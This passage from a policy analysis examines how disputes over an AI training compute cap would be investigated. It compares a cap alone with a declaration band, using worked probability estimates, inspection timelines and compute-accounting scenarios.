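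A factor of 1.5 is wide enough only if the evidence is fairly good. If the government's central guess is 40% utilisation, the factor covers 27% to 60%, but it leaves no room for mistakes about the chips, the dates or the number format. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by confidence, and even the best label, "Confident", means only a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three.

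### With only a cap

Nobody outside the developer has to know about the run in January, and the developer's own government may not know either. The developer releases the model on 1 March with a technical report that gives the total as 0.8. Foreign analysts spend a month identifying the data centre and working out the dates, and their government raises a concern on 1 April.

By then the run has been over for nine weeks, so no authority can pause it, and thousands of people may have downloaded the model. The only records are those the developer kept for its own purposes. If its software deletes detailed chip logs after 60 days, the last of them were deleted on 28 March without any bad faith on the developer's part.

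The technical report still exists, but it may not list which training stages the compute total covers. In a chart in *Limite 1B*, for example, one model's compute figure covers only a middle stage of training on one trillion tokens, and another's covers a single specialised stage.

The accusing government presents its estimate first, then the developer's state answers. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council could ask its technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It could also approve a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours, but the chips would have been doing other work since January.

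The experts would have to decide without the best evidence whether the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and the two sides may read the counting rules differently. If the experts' answer led the council to find a violation, the council could require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

### What one estimate proves

On a logarithmic scale, an uncertainty factor of 1.5 means a standard deviation of ln 1.5 ÷ 1.96 = 0.207. If the run used 1.1, an estimate of 1.1 is at the peak of the bell curve. If it used 0.8, the estimate is too high by ln(1.1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.318, or 1.54 standard deviations. At that distance the curve is at 31% of its peak height. The estimate therefore favours a true value of 1.1 over 0.8 by about 3.3 to 1.

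To turn this into a probability, the council also needs the odds of compliance before the estimate arrived. If nine out of ten declarations like this one are honest, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 ÷ 3.3, or about 2.7 to 1, so there is still a 73% chance that the developer complied. If the council starts at 1 to 1 instead, the chance is only 23%.

The result also depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimate:

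| Accuracy of the 1.1 estimate | How far it favours 1.1 over 0.8 | Chance of compliance, starting at 9 to 1 | Chance of compliance, starting at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's "Confident" label | 1.1 to 1 | 89% | 47% |
| Factor of 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 86% | 40% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 3.3 to 1 | 73% | 23% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 17 to 1 | 35% | 6% |

Two governments can accept the same estimate and arithmetic but reach opposite conclusions because only one trusts the developer's state. Under a cap alone, they have little to base that trust on except the state's general reputation, but a band can also give them a record of checked declarations. If inspectors had checked 30 earlier declarations and found none seriously false, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% were false, which is close to starting odds of 9 to 1. Those odds would be too high for a run near the cap if most checks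 were on small runs that nobody had a reason to misstate.

Comparing only 0.8 and 1.1 also makes the case for a breach look as strong as possible, because 1.1 fits the estimate best. A true total of 1.5 fits it hardly better than 0.8. Suppose instead that a breach could be any size between the cap and twice the cap, with all sizes equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is then only about 1.7 times as likely under a breach as under a total of 0.8, so starting odds of 9 to 1 in favour of compliance leave an 84% chance of compliance.

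If the chance of compliance is 73%, a council that punished the developer's state would be wrong about three times in four. A 27% chance of a breach is still a good reason to demand records. The council can wait for them because a single run at 1.1 would be only slightly over the limit. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned similarly about Soviet nuclear tests, according to van der Vink and Paine. They accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected to notice sustained testing above the limit and thought one mismeasured test would bring little military advantage.

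### Adding a second estimate

Suppose another government estimates the run at 0.85, also with an uncertainty factor of 1.5. It worked from the released model's parameter count and what it could learn about the training data, so its estimate does not depend on utilisation, and the errors in the two estimates should be roughly independent. An estimate based on electricity use, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a further check, would be less helpful because it gives the number of chip-hours, which analysts still have to multiply by an assumed utilisation.

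The pooled value of two equally accurate estimates is their geometric mean:

√(1.1 × 0.85) = 0.97.

Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for the pooled uncertainty. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = exp(ln K ÷ √n),

which is 1.33 for two methods with a factor of 1.5.

If the council again treats every total as equally likely beforehand on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the run exceeded the cap is about 41%, down from 68% with the first estimate alone. There is a 31% chance that the total was below 0.9, the top of the range in the sample declaration, and a 28% chance that it was between 0.9 and the cap, which would mean the developer understated a lawful run. These probabilities could not settle the case under any reasonable standard of proof.

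The two governments may also have measured different things, since only the chip-based estimate includes repeated calculations. If these came to 0.29, as in the sample declaration, that estimate drops from 1.1 to 0.81. The two estimates then nearly agree, and the chance of a breach falls to about 10%. The governments could check the 0.29 figure against the developer's records, but not with another satellite image.

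Calibration could change the result just as much, in either direction. Suppose the first government had already estimated ten declared runs from outside, then learned from inspected logs that its estimates were 25% too high on average, with the remaining scatter equal to an uncertainty factor of 1.3. Its corrected estimate for this run would be 0.88, which favours 0.8 over 1.1 by about 3 to 1. If its earlier estimates had instead been 10% too low on average, the corrected estimate would be 1.22, which favours 1.1 over 0.8 by about 110 to 1. A breach would then be 92% likely, even with starting odds of 9 to 1 for honesty. With a cap but no band, the government would have no declared runs to calibrate against.

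### The same run inside a band

With a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the developer files the sample declaration on 21 December 2026, because the run is 80 times larger than the threshold. The authority learns of the run three weeks before it starts. If the treaty provides for sharing hardware figures with other members, the foreign government learns of the run within days.

The government no longer needs satellites to reach its figure of 1.1, because the declared chip-hours and utilisation give the same total. In the declaration, 0.29 of that total is attributed to repeated calculations. On 23 December, before there is a run to complain about, the government can ask the authority to check that attribution.

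If the claim is still unresolved when training begins, inspectors have time to test it. On 18 January, after a week of training, the developer's count is 0.35 and the foreign government's is 0.48. Their ratio is the same as in the final dispute, but both are well below the cap. Even by the higher count, the run will not reach the cap until 25 January. Inspectors can use that week to re-run part of the training and count the operations.

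Whether anyone can pause the run depends on the treaty, and a system that only requires notice does not include this power. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors can refuse approval beforehand, but once a run is under way, the explicit power to pause it applies when monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. A disputed FLOP count does not clearly qualify. A treaty could add a narrower power that requires the developer to stop when the higher of the two counts reaches 0.9, here on 24 January, and wait for the inspectors' report. The developer could save the model and resume later. Two idle days would add about an eighth to the cost of a 16-day run, so the treaty should set a short time limit on the pause.

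If the dispute still reaches a panel of experts, the accuser speaks first but only has to identify the entry it doubts. The state then opens the logs. The panel has to decide whether repeated calculations made up a little over a quarter of all operations, using the hashes, saved copies and final report listed in the sample declaration.

The developer may still lose the dispute. If inspectors find in January that repeated calculations will come to only 0.05, the run is on course for 1.04. The developer then has to stop the run early, and its state avoids a breach that, under a cap alone, would have been discovered in April, if at all.

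### More post-training, and two runs that may be one

Suppose the declared run ends at 0.8 as planned, but in March the developer decides to improve the model with another 0.25 of reinforcement learning. If the treaty adds all stages together, the total is now 1.05. At the January pace, the extra training takes five days. Erben and colleagues warn that large-scale post-training leaves less time for notice, because the developer reuses an existing design and may need fewer preparatory experiments.

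Under a cap alone, foreign governments might first notice a better model in April, and then argue over whether it is a new model or the old one. With a band, the developer must file an update within a day of forecasting a total above 0.88, and the authority can reply that only 0.2 remains under the cap. A developer that files nothing takes a risk, because the released model will not match the final copy on record. Whether post-training counts is a matter for the treaty text, but the band makes the developer raise the question before using the compute.

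In a different case, a government discovers two undeclared runs of 0.6 and 0.5 and alleges that they were one run of 1.1. Under a cap alone, the developer exceeded the limit if the second run started from parameters that the first produced. If the second run started from scratch, both runs were lawful and the developer had no duty to declare either.

With a band, each run was at least 50 times the reporting threshold, so the developer broke the rules twice even if the runs were unrelated. The authority can penalise that immediately and demand the code and saved copies for both runs. Comparing the copies should show whether the second run continued the first. If the copies no longer exist, the link is as hard to prove as it would be without a band. Better measurement will not help, because both sides may already agree on the figures of 0.6 and 0.5.

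### Which disputes change

A band affects the three kinds of dispute differently, and it adds one of its own:

| What the parties disagree about | With only a cap | With a band |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute the run used, because one side does not know the inputs | Arises after release | Mostly removed, if other governments see the inputs or trust the inspectors |
| How much compute the run used, when the total is very close to the cap | Depends on which logs survive | Cheaper to investigate, but may remain |
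| Which operations count | First arises as part of an accusation | Arises earlier, often over a smaller run |
| Whether the declared run was all of the training, on known clusters | The accuser has to find the missing work | Cheaper, because the developer has to account for its chips |
| Whether there was other training on hidden clusters | Very hard to prove | Almost unchanged |
| Whether a run had to be declared | Does not arise | New |

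Good records cannot settle every case near the cap. If inspected logs show a total of 0.98 of the cap and are accurate to within 5%, there is about a 21% chance that the run exceeded it. A planning rule that keeps the whole declared range below the cap would make such cases rare.

For known clusters, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the operator shows what most of its chips were doing, so that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. Suppose inspectors have confirmed a total of 0.8, and a foreign government alleges that the developer did more training on the same cluster. If the developer can account for all but 90,000 chip-hours, the remaining time could have added at most 0.19 at 60% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, and the total would have stayed just below the cap.

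Compute accounting works only for chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities with just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though governments could search more thoroughly. They expect that as compute thresholds fall, monitoring declared facilities will remain workable but searching for hidden ones will stop working. A declaration band cannot fix this, because a developer with a hidden cluster has no reason to file a declaration.

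### The objection that disputes merely move

Judged by the number of borderline cases, a band just moves the dispute from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. On the earlier estimates, developers would file 800 to 2,000 notices a year for runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. If these runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 140 to 350 of them will be within a factor of 1.5 above the reporting threshold, and about as many undeclared runs will be just below it. Only about 70 to 180 declared runs will be that close to the cap. The band also adds other points of dispute, such as the inspection threshold and the forecast that triggers an update.

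Most of the new disputes are easy to avoid, however, because a developer that is unsure whether its run will pass 10^22 FLOP can file a notice anyway. If a short notice costs $200 to prepare and takes an official an hour to process, even 350 unnecessary notices would cost developers $70,000 and occupy one official for about nine weeks. A developer that is unsure whether its run will pass the cap can avoid a dispute only by training a smaller model.

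The stakes are also much lower. If a developer says it used 0.9 × 10^22 FLOP and the authority thinks it was 1.1 × 10^22, the worst likely outcome is a late notice and a fee. For the run to have broken the cap, the authority's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 90. The many incomplete declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest that governments can tolerate small filing errors.

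Some of the disputes that move are also worth having early. If the authority decides in a case about a 10^22 FLOP run that repeated calculations do not count, the same rule applies to a run near the cap. But the parties have to be willing to decide, and the twelve-year delay over chemical mixtures shows that filing declarations does not guarantee that they will be.

The argument that filing errors have only minor consequences fails if the treaty attaches serious ones to them. The presumption about superintelligence in the draft by Scher and colleagues could do this, and the case of Iraq shows how much an omission can matter between enemies. Drafters can limit this risk by stating that a missed notice for a run below 10^23 FLOP leads only to a fee if the developer files it within, say, 30 days of discovering the omission, and that no government may cite the omission as evidence of a breach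 of the cap.
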